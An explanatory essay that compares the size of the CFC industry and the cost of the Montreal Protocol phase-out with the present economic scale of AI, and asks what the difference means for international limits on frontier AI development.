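# The economic weight of AI and of CFCs, and what the difference means for limiting AI

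## What does the comparison between CFCs and AI claim?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments first cut and then ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. People who want governments to limit artificial intelligence often cite it as a precedent, because nearly every country agreed to give up a product that companies were selling. The usual reply is that AI involves far more money. CFCs brought in billions of dollars a year, whereas AI attracts investment and stock-market valuations in the trillions, and its backers expect it to raise growth across the economy.

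The strength of that reply depends on whether one measures the size of an industry or the loss from restricting it, which can differ greatly. A "limit" here means a binding rule that stops, caps or delays the development or use of something; a duty to report or to run tests doesn't count. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones.

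### The chemicals and the treaty

Manufacturers first put CFCs into refrigerators because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). CFCs were next used in air conditioning, and eventually their biggest use was as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine atoms there. Chlorine breaks ozone apart without being used up, so a small amount does a lot of damage. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and a 1971 estimate was that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

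The United States, which accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. European governments refused to follow because they thought the science was too speculative to justify the expense. Britain, home of the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries, was especially reluctant. Talks made no progress for years. A 1985 paper changed attitudes by reporting that ozone above Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The following year DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, endorsed an international freeze on emissions, around the time American industry was making real progress on safe substitutes.

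In the negotiations, the Americans proposed a 95% reduction and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998, with a freeze from 1992 on halons, a related group of chemicals. Developing countries could raise their use up to a set level for ten years, then had another ten years to cut it by half. Richer countries also paid into a fund, initially $400 million, to help developing countries, and the treaty included trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000.

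The parties are now finishing the phase-out of HCFCs and cutting back HFCs, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a record of the treaty's latest working-group meeting. HCFCs, which destroy less ozone than CFCs, were early replacements for them, and HFCs later replaced HCFCs. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, attributed to unusual weather. Without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals since 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger. NOAA still expects the layer to recover later this century.

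### Why the Protocol comes up in debates about AI

*The Feasibility of a Pause*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, lists the Montreal Protocol first among its modern precedents for a halt to frontier AI development, ahead of the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. PauseAI thinks AI might be easier to pause than CFCs were to phase out in one respect, because a pause on new systems would not take away products that people already use and enjoy.

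*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, is more cautious about the comparison. It says that action on ozone succeeded because scientists agreed about the risk, alternatives could be identified, and the deal addressed who would bear the costs. It warns that AI moves faster than the environmental problems, involves a wider mix of actors, and has more immediate consequences for competition.

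Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI combines two kinds of problem that earlier treaties handled separately. It resembles nuclear and biological weapons in that many people think it could cause human extinction, and it resembles the subjects of environmental regulation in that restricting it may mean giving up economic benefits, at least in the short term. Arms control gives little guidance on the second problem, because states that renounced biological weapons did not have to close down a consumer industry. Renouncing CFCs did require this, on a modest scale, so people look to the Montreal Protocol to learn whether governments will accept that kind of economic loss. This is why the economic objection applies to the comparison with the Protocol rather than to comparisons with the weapons treaties.

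### Ten billion against four trillion

Aaron Scher quantified the difference in an August 2025 talk. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he presents a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs, restrict AI research and move AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. He cites the Montreal Protocol as one of his precedents but doesn't rely on it heavily. He argues that governments have done comparable things before, not that this one would be easy. The published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise treats precedents as evidence that states can carry out such a plan, and says that separate arguments are needed to show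 it would be effective.

Scher then lists ways AI differs from the precedents, including that "the perceived upside for AI could be quite high." He says the market for CFCs around the time of the Protocol was on the order of $10 billion, while the stock of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion. He concludes that the AI industry is "something like one and a half orders of magnitude larger", but adds that the bounds are wide and the exact difference is hard to know.

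The arithmetic is wrong. Four trillion divided by ten billion is 400, which is 2.6 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). One and a half orders of magnitude would be a factor of about 30.

The bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. The $10 billion is annual sales of CFCs. The $4 trillion is Nvidia's market value, the total price of its shares, which reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Dividing one by the other is a bit like comparing one family's yearly income with the price of another family's house.

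It is fairer to compare sales with sales. Nvidia reported revenue of about $130 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2025, the last full year before the talk. That is 13 times Scher's $10 billion figure for CFCs. But US consumer prices have risen roughly 2.8-fold since the Protocol was agreed in 1987, so $10 billion then corresponds to about $28 billion in 2025, which reduces the factor to a little under five. Nvidia was growing so fast that the choice of months matters. Its sales for the year to July 2025 were about $165 billion, which makes the factor nearly six. Scher does not specify whether his figure is already in present-day money; if it is, the factor stays at about 13. Comparing sales therefore reduces the gap from a factor of 400 to somewhere between about 5 and 13.

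One can also compare market values, but only by inventing some numbers. If the whole CFC business had been a single company with a 10% profit margin, and investors had valued it at 15 times its yearly profit, it would have been worth $15 billion in 1987, or about $42 billion in 2025 money. Nvidia at $4 trillion would be worth about 95 times as much. The profit margin and the multiple are guesses, and different guesses would change the result a good deal. But the gap would very probably remain far wider than the gap in sales, because investors were paying for Nvidia's unusually high profits and expected growth.

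So Scher's spoken figure, a factor of about 30, falls between the two like-for-like answers, though largely by chance. Market value is arguably the better measure of the perceived upside he was discussing, because it reflects expectations. But it covers only the upside for one company's shareholders, while the CFC figure covers a whole industry. Scher also mentions that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill everyone, including its makers, so part of the perceived upside may not exist.

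### What a ban takes away

Even a perfect comparison of sales would leave out how much worse off a limit would make people, which matters most to a government considering one. An invented example shows why.

Suppose that buyers use 100 million kilograms of a cooling fluid each year and pay $10 a kilogram, so annual sales are $1 billion. The makers keep $1 of every $10 as profit, or $100 million a year. At 15 times yearly profit, their shares have a market value of $1.5 billion. Buyers would have paid up to $30 for each kilogram. The $20 difference is their consumer surplus, which totals $2 billion a year.

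Now suppose the government bans the fluid, and everybody switches to another that cools exactly as well, sells for $10.50 a kilogram and earns its makers the same $1 a kilogram. Buyers pay 50 cents more per kilogram, or $50 million a year. The old fluid's makers lose $100 million in profit and the new fluid's makers gain $100 million, so those cancel out. If one company makes both, its profit may barely change. The forgone benefit, meaning the benefit with the banned thing minus the benefit with the next best option that remains allowed, is $50 million a year, or a twentieth of the old fluid's annual sales.

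If no other fluid existed, buyers would lose their entire $2 billion of surplus and the makers would lose their $100 million of profit. The forgone benefit would be 42 times as large, even though the product's sales are the same.

| Measure | With a near-equal alternative | With no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Market value | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
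| Consumer surplus, per year | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Forgone benefit of a ban, per year | $0.05 billion | $2.1 billion |

These figures cover only what users and makers gain from the fluid, not the harm it does, which would be the reason for banning it.

The same reasoning applies to AI, but "the next best option" depends heavily on what the limit prohibits. In the version of Scher's treaty meant for a world without dangerous models, large training runs stop but people may keep running the models they already have. Users would then forgo the improvement of some future model over today's, not AI altogether. That improvement could be very large or fairly small, and we can't determine which from Nvidia's share price on a given day in 2025.

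### A different kind of technology

Sales figures may also mislead about the stakes because some inventions are what economists call general-purpose technologies. The standard definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. Such a technology is an input to many industries, has a lot of room for improvement, and, as it improves, makes research and invention more productive in the industries that use it. Steam engines and electric motors are the classic examples.

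CFCs loosely meet the first part of the definition, since their uses in refrigeration, foams, cleaning and spray cans were fairly broad. They don't meet the rest, because the CFC in a 1985 refrigerator was no better than it had been decades earlier, and other industries didn't need new versions of it to invent things of their own.

If AI fits the definition, as forecasts of faster growth across the whole economy assume, then much of its benefit will come through other companies' products and inventions that nobody has made yet. Sales of chips and AI subscriptions would leave out most of that benefit. A substitute would also be harder to define. A chemist replacing a refrigerant knows that the new fluid must boil at a suitable temperature and must not be flammable or toxic. Nobody can write a comparable specification for replacing the next generation of AI, because its uses are not yet known.

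### An easy problem, or a decision that somebody had to make?

On the Protocol's anniversary in September 2024, Tom Dlal posted a tribute to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members often discuss risks from AI. The replies include two opposing views of the case. One is that ozone was an exceptionally easy problem, with a concentrated industry, very few plants and simple substitute technologies, so people are wrong to find it encouraging for AI or climate. The other is that countries still had to make a joint decision, and that AI is concentrated too, since a handful of labs, all in one country, build the frontier models. On this view, "you could fairly easily largely pause them for a little while", whether or not that would be a good idea, and people underrate what is doable when the political will exists.

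Both sides think concentration makes restraint easier, and they are probably right, though the claim that AI development is concentrated in a single country is no longer well supported. Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. Hardware production is more concentrated. Scher estimates, speculatively by his own account, that about three factories in the world make the main processors in AI chips.

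Limiting CFCs didn't look easy at the time. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone damage was "purely speculative", and the early attempts at international cooperation failed completely. Substitutes weren't ready either. In Sunstein's account, American companies began looking for them under pressure from public concern and restrictions at home, and were keener to develop them once they could expect an international market. So CFCs became easy to replace partly because governments were limiting them.

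That supports the more hopeful reading only up to a point, because regulation could not have produced a fluid that was chemically impossible. For frontier AI, the obvious substitutes are existing models and narrower systems built for particular jobs. The cost of a limit depends on how closely these could match what more capable systems would have done.

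## How large was the CFC business, and what did giving it up cost?

Making CFCs was a small business by the chemical industry's standards. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year in March 1988, when DuPont announced that it would stop producing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. CFC users had much more at stake, because households, supermarkets and office buildings owned cooling equipment worth many times the chemicals' yearly sales, and most of it could not use substitutes without modification.

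### A cheap chemical with thin profits

The $2.7 billion almost certainly refers to the whole world. CFCs cost about $2,250 a tonne, according to the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992). At that price, $2.7 billion buys 1.2 million tonnes, which is close to world output in the late 1980s. The United States used 650 to 700 million pounds a year, or about 300,000 tonnes, according to Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. That amount would have cost only about $0.7 billion.

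So Scher's figure of $10 billion for the CFC market is nearly four times too high, unless he was counting something besides the chemicals. The $2.7 billion figure puts Nvidia's yearly sales around the time of his talk at about 17 to 22 times those of the CFC industry after adjusting for inflation, rather than 5 to 13 times. CFC sales were about 0.015% of the world economy.

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe's study of the company's strategy. A quarter of $2.7 billion is a little under $0.7 billion. DuPont's total sales in 1987 were about $30 billion, so CFCs probably brought in around 2% of its revenue. This estimate is rough because DuPont's market share may have changed by 1987.

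Profits were low too. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, had earned little since the late 1970s. When Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans, producers had more factory capacity than they needed and couldn't raise prices. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the inflation-adjusted price stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts. Car mechanics let leftover CFCs escape into the air because saving them wasn't worth the trouble. The main exception was CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, which was more profitable.

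The replacements looked like a better business than CFCs. They were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected its total revenue to rise even though it would sell less. This helps explain why DuPont came to support international controls in 1986. Like the firm that made both cooling fluids in the invented example, it had little profit to lose from them.

### What the users owned

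Industry spokesmen preferred to talk about the businesses that used CFCs. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that industries directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Maxwell and Briscoe take these figures from a March 1975 article in Barron's, a financial weekly. The $8 billion is equivalent to about $17 billion in 1987 dollars, more than 20 times what American buyers were paying for the chemicals themselves.

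DuPont was arguing against regulation at the time, and the figures measure how much business had some link to CFCs, not how much would disappear without them. A refrigerator company will keep making refrigerators if it can find another fluid to use. The first real test came in 1978, when the United States banned CFC spray cans. Production of those cans fell by nearly 95%, but in Sunstein's account the change was quick and imposed little cost. People still bought deodorant, which came with a different propellant or in a pump or a stick.

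CFCs were harder to give up in cooling, because the equipment was expensive and lasted for years. By the early 1990s Americans had about $135 billion worth of air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment, according to a 1993 Congressional Research Service report that Lieberman cites. He counts about 140 million vehicles with CFC air conditioners, 150 million household refrigerators and at least 80,000 chillers, the large machines that cool office buildings and hospitals. Much of this equipment could last 10 to 25 years, and the leakier kinds needed topping up with CFCs. The equipment was worth nearly 200 times as much as the country's annual supply of CFCs.

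In January 1990 the Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, a trade association, warned that this equipment could not keep running through a CFC phase-out. "We will see shutdowns of refrigeration equipment in supermarkets," it said, and it predicted the same for the chillers in office buildings, hotels and hospitals. The quotation is from a 2009 report by a committee of the House of Representatives, as cited by the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation.

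No wave of shutdowns followed. The law stopped companies from producing CFCs but let owners keep using their existing machines. Owners could fix leaks, store some CFCs for later, buy recycled supplies, or convert the machine to another fluid. Lieberman, who thought the phase-out was far too hasty, still expected about half the owners of the most common type of chiller to keep running it on CFCs, after spending $20,000 to $30,000 to reduce leaks and store some refrigerant. Converting a chiller would cost about $50,000 on average, and replacing it about $120,000. These are serious expenses for a building owner, but much less serious than a hospital losing its cooling.

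### One kilogram in a refrigerator

The price of CFCs mattered little because they made up a small part of the price of the finished product. A household refrigerator, for example, cost $500 to $1,500 and contained about a kilogram of CFCs, worth $2.25. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which would add only about $9 to $20 to the cost of a refrigerator. The forecast was fairly accurate. In 1994 the most common replacement, HFC-134a, sold for at least $7 a pound, whereas CFCs had cost less than $1 a pound before the restrictions.

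Redesigning refrigerators cost more than filling them with CFC substitutes. The National Academies assumed that each new refrigerator would cost an extra $60 altogether, and Lieberman reported that at least one early model cost $100 more than its CFC equivalent. A refrigerator often lasts 15 years or more, so $60 works out to $4 a year, and few people would give up refrigeration to save that much.

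Some users could give up CFCs at almost no cost, or even save money. Hydrocarbon propellants for spray cans cost $0.65 a kilogram, compared with $2.25 for CFCs, but they are flammable, and a factory had to spend about $100,000 per production line to handle them safely. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their manufacturing so that the boards didn't need cleaning. They did this faster than DuPont expected, and DuPont lost part of its most profitable remaining CFC business as a result.

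The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to put all of these choices into a single model. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) divides CFC use into 74 applications and starts from nearly 900 possible ways of reducing it. The analysts rejected about 350 as unsafe, impractical or too expensive, and had around 300 left after removing incompatible options. For each one they calculated a "trigger price", which was how much the price of CFCs would have to rise before a company saved money by making the change. They then added options, starting with the cheapest, until the total reduction was enough to meet the legal limit. The trigger price of the last option they needed was the predicted rise in the price of CFCs.

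In EPA's pessimistic case, where industry adapts slowly, a freeze at 1986 levels would cut the use of CFCs as solvents by 49% in 1989, compared with what companies would have used without a limit. CFC use would fall by 64% in packaging foam but by only 2% in car air conditioning, because existing machines couldn't take another fluid without being changed. By 1998, with HFC-134a available, use in car air conditioning could fall by 62%. Because the limit applied to total CFC use, companies with easy alternatives could cut back first, which gave the others more time to adapt.

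### Higher prices are not the same as lost benefits

EPA's model also separates the extra money users pay for CFCs from the cost of using fewer of them, though users would have experienced both as a single higher bill. In the pessimistic case, the freeze raises the price of CFCs by $6.69 a kilogram in 1989, to more than four times its earlier level, and users pay about $2 billion more that year for the CFCs they still buy. The extra labour, materials and equipment needed to provide the same goods with fewer CFCs cost $47 million.

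The $2 billion is what economists call a transfer. Users lose it and producers gain it, because they can charge more when the product is scarce. If the government taxes CFCs, it collects some of the money instead. Either way, the country as a whole is not $2 billion poorer. The $47 million is a real loss and belongs in the forgone benefit, because replacing CFCs takes people and materials that could have done something else. A user who judged the cost of the freeze by the bill for CFCs would have overestimated the loss to society more than fortyfold.

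The difference shrinks as the limit gets tighter, because there are fewer CFCs left to overpay for and the remaining users have to turn to more expensive alternatives. By 2025, the real cost in the model is $1.24 billion a year and the transfer is $0.94 billion.

### How much did the whole phase-out cost?

Published cost estimates range from $21 billion to $235 billion, but they cover different countries, periods and limits. The table converts each estimate to a yearly figure and divides it by the size of the economy at about the time of the estimate. EPA's total uses a discount rate of 2% a year, which gives less weight to later costs. Its yearly figure is the constant payment that would add up to that total at the same rate.

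| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Per year | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | US, 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons, to 2075 | $21 billion, or $39.5 billion if industry adapts slowly | $0.5 to $1.0 billion | 0.01% to 0.02% of US output |
| National Academies, 1992 | World, full CFC phase-out | not given | $6.3 billion | 0.03% of world output |
| National Academies, 1992 | US, full CFC phase-out | not given | $2.0 billion | 0.03% of US output |
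| Lieberman, 1994 | US, cooling equipment only, 1994 to 2003 | $44.5 to $99.4 billion | $4.5 to $9.9 billion | 0.06% to 0.14% of US output |
| Canadian study, 1997, as given by Sunstein | World, 1987 to 2060 | $235 billion | $3.2 billion | 0.01% of world output |

Sunstein gives $21 billion as the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the United States. That figure covers only the treaty's first version and depends on industry adapting quickly. EPA gives a range of $24 to $65 billion for the strictest option it studied, in which the United States cuts its CFC use by 80%. Neither estimate covers a complete phase-out, which is what happened. A later study for the agency put the cost of a complete phase-out at $9 billion up to 2000.

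The National Academies based their estimate on the number of machines and the extra cost of each. They counted 500 million refrigerators worldwide at an extra $60 each ($30 billion), 200 million car air conditioners at $50 each ($10 billion), and 150,000 chillers at $25,000 each ($3.75 billion). They spread these costs over the life of the equipment and added the higher price of the substitutes. Their total leaves out taxes and any loss from scrapping equipment early. It also assumes that the substitutes would cost only two or three times as much as CFCs, which was too low for HFC-134a in its first years. The true cost of a fast phase-out was therefore probably higher.

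Lieberman focused mainly on the equipment people already had. By 1994 the United States had moved up its deadline for ending CFC production to the end of 1995, so owners had much less time than EPA had assumed in 1988. Cars account for more than 40% of even his highest total. He assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two air-conditioning services over the decade, and that each service would cost $100 to $150 more than before.

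Some of that is a transfer in EPA's sense. In 1994 the federal government taxed CFCs at $4.35 a pound, and a car could need up to three pounds, so as much as $13 of the extra garage bill was tax. Scarcity had also pushed up the pre-tax price.

The top of Lieberman's range also depends heavily on electricity. He allows up to $32.1 billion for the extra power machines use without CFCs, a figure from the middle of what he calls a hypothetical range. EPA, the Department of Energy and the makers of the substitutes had found little or no increase. Lieberman replies that they compared new machines with old ones, and that a new CFC machine might have used even less power. The objection is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how large the difference was. Without the extra electricity, his range is $44.5 to $67.3 billion.

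He leaves out solvents, foams and spray cans, which made up more than half of American CFC use. The omission probably matters less than that share suggests, because he agrees that solvents and cleaning agents had effective, economical replacements. Even if his highest figure is right, the phase-out cost each American household about $99 a year for ten years.

The Canadian study is harder to assess because Sunstein gives only its results, which he takes from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. Its estimate of the average yearly cost is about half the National Academies' figure, perhaps because it averages the high costs of the early years over more than seven decades.

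*An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, written at DuPont's fluorochemicals business after CFC levels had started to decline, calls the economic costs high and expects tens of billions of dollars more. This is compatible with most of the estimates above. Such a sum is very small relative to the world economy over several decades, even though it is a lot for the owners of air conditioners.

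By the National Academies' figure, the phase-out cost $6.3 billion a year, about twice what CFCs themselves sold for (around $3 billion a year in the same prices). In the invented example with a near-equal alternative, the forgone benefit was only a twentieth of sales, but the real substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, and people had to modify or redesign the machines that used CFCs. Annual sales were therefore a poor guide to the forgone benefit even in this case, because they understated it. The phase-out was affordable mainly because the world spent so little on CFCs.

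These costs don't account for the harm the treaty prevented. The EPA valued that harm at about $3.6 trillion for the United States alone, nearly all of it from avoided skin cancer deaths.

### Were the forecasts too high?

Almost all of these numbers are predictions, and people often say that industry and government overestimate the cost of environmental rules in advance. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predictions with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 of them and too low for 6. Often it was too high because the rule reduced pollution less than planned, which also made it less expensive. That can't explain a low cost for giving up CFCs, because countries cut them much further than the 1987 treaty required.

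For the Protocol, Sunstein says that the cost to the United States turned out even lower than the predicted $21 billion, and he credits new technology. Hammitt (2000) tested cost forecasts more directly in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* He compared American forecasts of the cost of reducing CFC use a little further, made shortly before and after the treaty, with estimates based on the prices that buyers later paid. A company will buy another kilogram only if avoiding it would cost more, so when supply is limited, the market price roughly equals the cost of the last and most difficult reduction.

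The numbers above allow a crude version of this. In its pessimistic case, EPA expected the price of CFCs to rise by $5.48 a kilogram once the 50% cut took effect. By 1994 the wholesale price had reached $8 to $10 a pound including tax. In EPA's 1985 dollars, that is a rise of roughly $11 to $14 a kilogram, at least twice the forecast.

The comparison shows that a tighter and faster limit made the remaining CFCs very expensive, even though substitutes were arriving. It doesn't mean that EPA was too optimistic. By 1994 the limit was a 75% cut, with a complete end to production less than two years away, which was stricter than anything EPA had modelled. The last reductions are also the most expensive, so a high price for them is compatible with a low total cost.

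### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

American companies were already looking for CFC substitutes because of pressure at home, so it is unclear how much the treaty itself added. The Protocol only confirmed a change that was already cheap if the substitutes were ready in 1987, but if the treaty helped to produce them, governments lowered the cost of the limit by agreeing to it.

The first version is partly true. Chemists had known many of the candidate molecules since the 1930s, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the phase-out was feasible because producers had identified several alternatives by the early 1980s. But identifying a molecule did not mean producers could sell it in bulk. DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes around that time, because no customer would pay several times as much for one while CFCs were legal. In 1988 the company still thought that alternatives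 for its main refrigerants were at least five years away. It had also just found that a promising replacement for an electronics solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for the treaty's effect in patents and scientific articles. She listed 14 molecules that experts had regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name these molecules go by. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of them. Few dated from before 1987, and the numbers were not growing much until then, but they climbed steeply afterward.

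A rise after 1987 could have other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the 14 molecules with other industrial chemicals, including benzene and formaldehyde, that have similar uses but nothing to do with the ozone layer. Relative to that group, patents on the CFC substitutes increased by about 400% and articles by about 500%. When she instead used a weighted mix of the other chemicals, chosen to match the substitutes' earlier history, the increases were about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The effect is large by either method, but its exact size is quite uncertain.

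She also considered whether companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. If so, they should have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed. Instead, patent numbers rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because patents grew about as much for molecules that never went into consumer appliances.

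The method has more trouble separating the effect of the treaty from that of national laws. By 1986 a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobbying group already believed that strict American regulation was coming unless companies acted. Like the treaty, that expectation would have encouraged research on CFC substitutes but not on benzene, so the threat of American regulation may explain some of the increase. Patent counts also don't measure how much money the new research saved.

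Still, the evidence fits better with Dugoua's interpretation that governments agreed to a target industry expected to be able to meet, and that companies then did the work because they had to. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the substitutes were ready to use in 1987. Many of the early reductions came from recycling CFCs and wasting less of them. Replacing the refrigerants that required new chemicals and machines could wait until the research was further along.

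## How much of the economy rests on AI now, and how much growth is expected from it?

AI has become a very large business, but most of the money in it comes from companies building for future demand, and much less comes from people who use AI. Economists' forecasts of what this building will add over the next ten years range from about 1% of extra output to an economy many times its present size.

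### Sales

CFCs brought in $2.7 billion a year, or about $7.8 billion in 2026 money. The closest equivalent for AI is the revenue of the companies that develop it or make its chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the updated version of its October filing to go public, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate the two companies together would take in $108 billion a year, about 14 times the inflation-adjusted sales of the whole CFC industry.

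Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about double the figure for a year earlier, and the company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia takes in as much in six days as CFC producers did in a year. Its yearly sales would be about 0.4% of world output, whereas CFC sales were about 0.015%.

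Adding Nvidia's sales to the AI developers' would count some money twice, because developers pay cloud companies for computing and the cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia. For every dollar that customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI, data-centre owners paid Nvidia about four. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because the cloud companies have other customers and use AI in their own search engines and advertising. Still, Nvidia's revenue depends heavily on how much AI its customers expect to sell later.

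Profits are uneven too. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributes the loss mainly to computing bought on expensive short-term contracts. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company lost $104 billion over the first nine months of the year, though much of that came from a one-off charge. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

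Sales figures also leave out some of what users gain. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. For customers who would have bought anyway, those savings are consumer surplus, even though they make the industry look smaller.

### Spending on data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

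The total is only a rough measure of investment in AI, because it includes things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out every other company that builds data centres. Another count, which covers only the AI-related projects of six cloud companies, comes to more than $850 billion for 2026, up 83% from 2025, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg analysis. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* put world investment in data centres at $580 billion in 2025, more than the $540 billion that went into oil supply.

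The CFC phase-out threatened equipment more than chemical sales, so equipment is a fairer comparison. Americans owned about $135 billion worth of air conditioners and refrigeration machines in the early 1990s, or roughly $310 billion in 2026 money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much in about five months.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of its sales at the third-quarter rate, so the plan makes sense only if sales keep growing fast.

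### Share prices

Nvidia's market value is usually above $5 trillion and makes up about 8% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The index has gained nearly $32 trillion since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) attributes more than half of that gain to ten companies linked to AI.

AI's share of the stock market depends on which companies are included. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, gets 48.68% by adding up 41 companies: 29 that work directly on AI, eight electricity and other utilities, and four makers of heavy equipment. This counts the full value of each company, including business that would continue without AI, such as Amazon's retail sales and a utility's supply to homes. So the 49% is better read as the share of the market in companies whose prices move with AI, and the value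 that depends on AI is smaller.

Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, shows how much a company's market value can change while its product stays equally useful. Two days before, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold its shares at $83. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97, which left the company's market value about $250 billion lower than at the opening.

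### How much of American growth comes from AI investment?

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) found that investment in AI-related categories added almost one percentage point to US growth in the first nine months of 2025, or nearly two fifths of the total. These categories include all software and research spending, whether or not it is for AI, and the figure doesn't subtract imports.

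AI investment adds much less to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, when the equipment is imported. If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders $40 million to put up a hall for them, investment rises by $140 million. Statisticians then subtract the $100 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, used this reasoning in early 2026 when he said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025.

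The spending plans allow a crude estimate of the contribution to US growth in 2026. The six cloud companies plan to raise their spending by 83% to $850 billion. The increase of about $385 billion equals 1.2% of an economy of about $31 trillion. If all of it went to American goods and services, it would add 1.2 percentage points to growth before adjusting for inflation. If 60% went to imported equipment, the contribution would fall to about half a point. The 60% is a guess, based on chips and servers making up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Subtracting the full value of imports may also understate the contribution, because Nvidia keeps about three quarters of the price of its products as gross margin, and some of that is income for Americans even when a factory in Asia makes the chips.

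Half a percentage point of growth would still be a lot for one kind of investment, but it comes from building data centres, not from using them. A data centre that nobody ended up needing would raise GDP in 2026 by as much as a useful one. If spending on data centres levelled off at $850 billion a year, it would stop contributing to growth.

### What has AI done for productivity so far?

Gains from using AI should eventually appear in productivity, the amount that people produce per hour of work. American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the 1940s, higher than the 2010s average of about 1.5%, and well below the nearly 3% of the decade after 1995, when companies were adopting computers and the internet. AI could account for part of the improvement on the 2010s, but we can't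 tell how much from the total alone.

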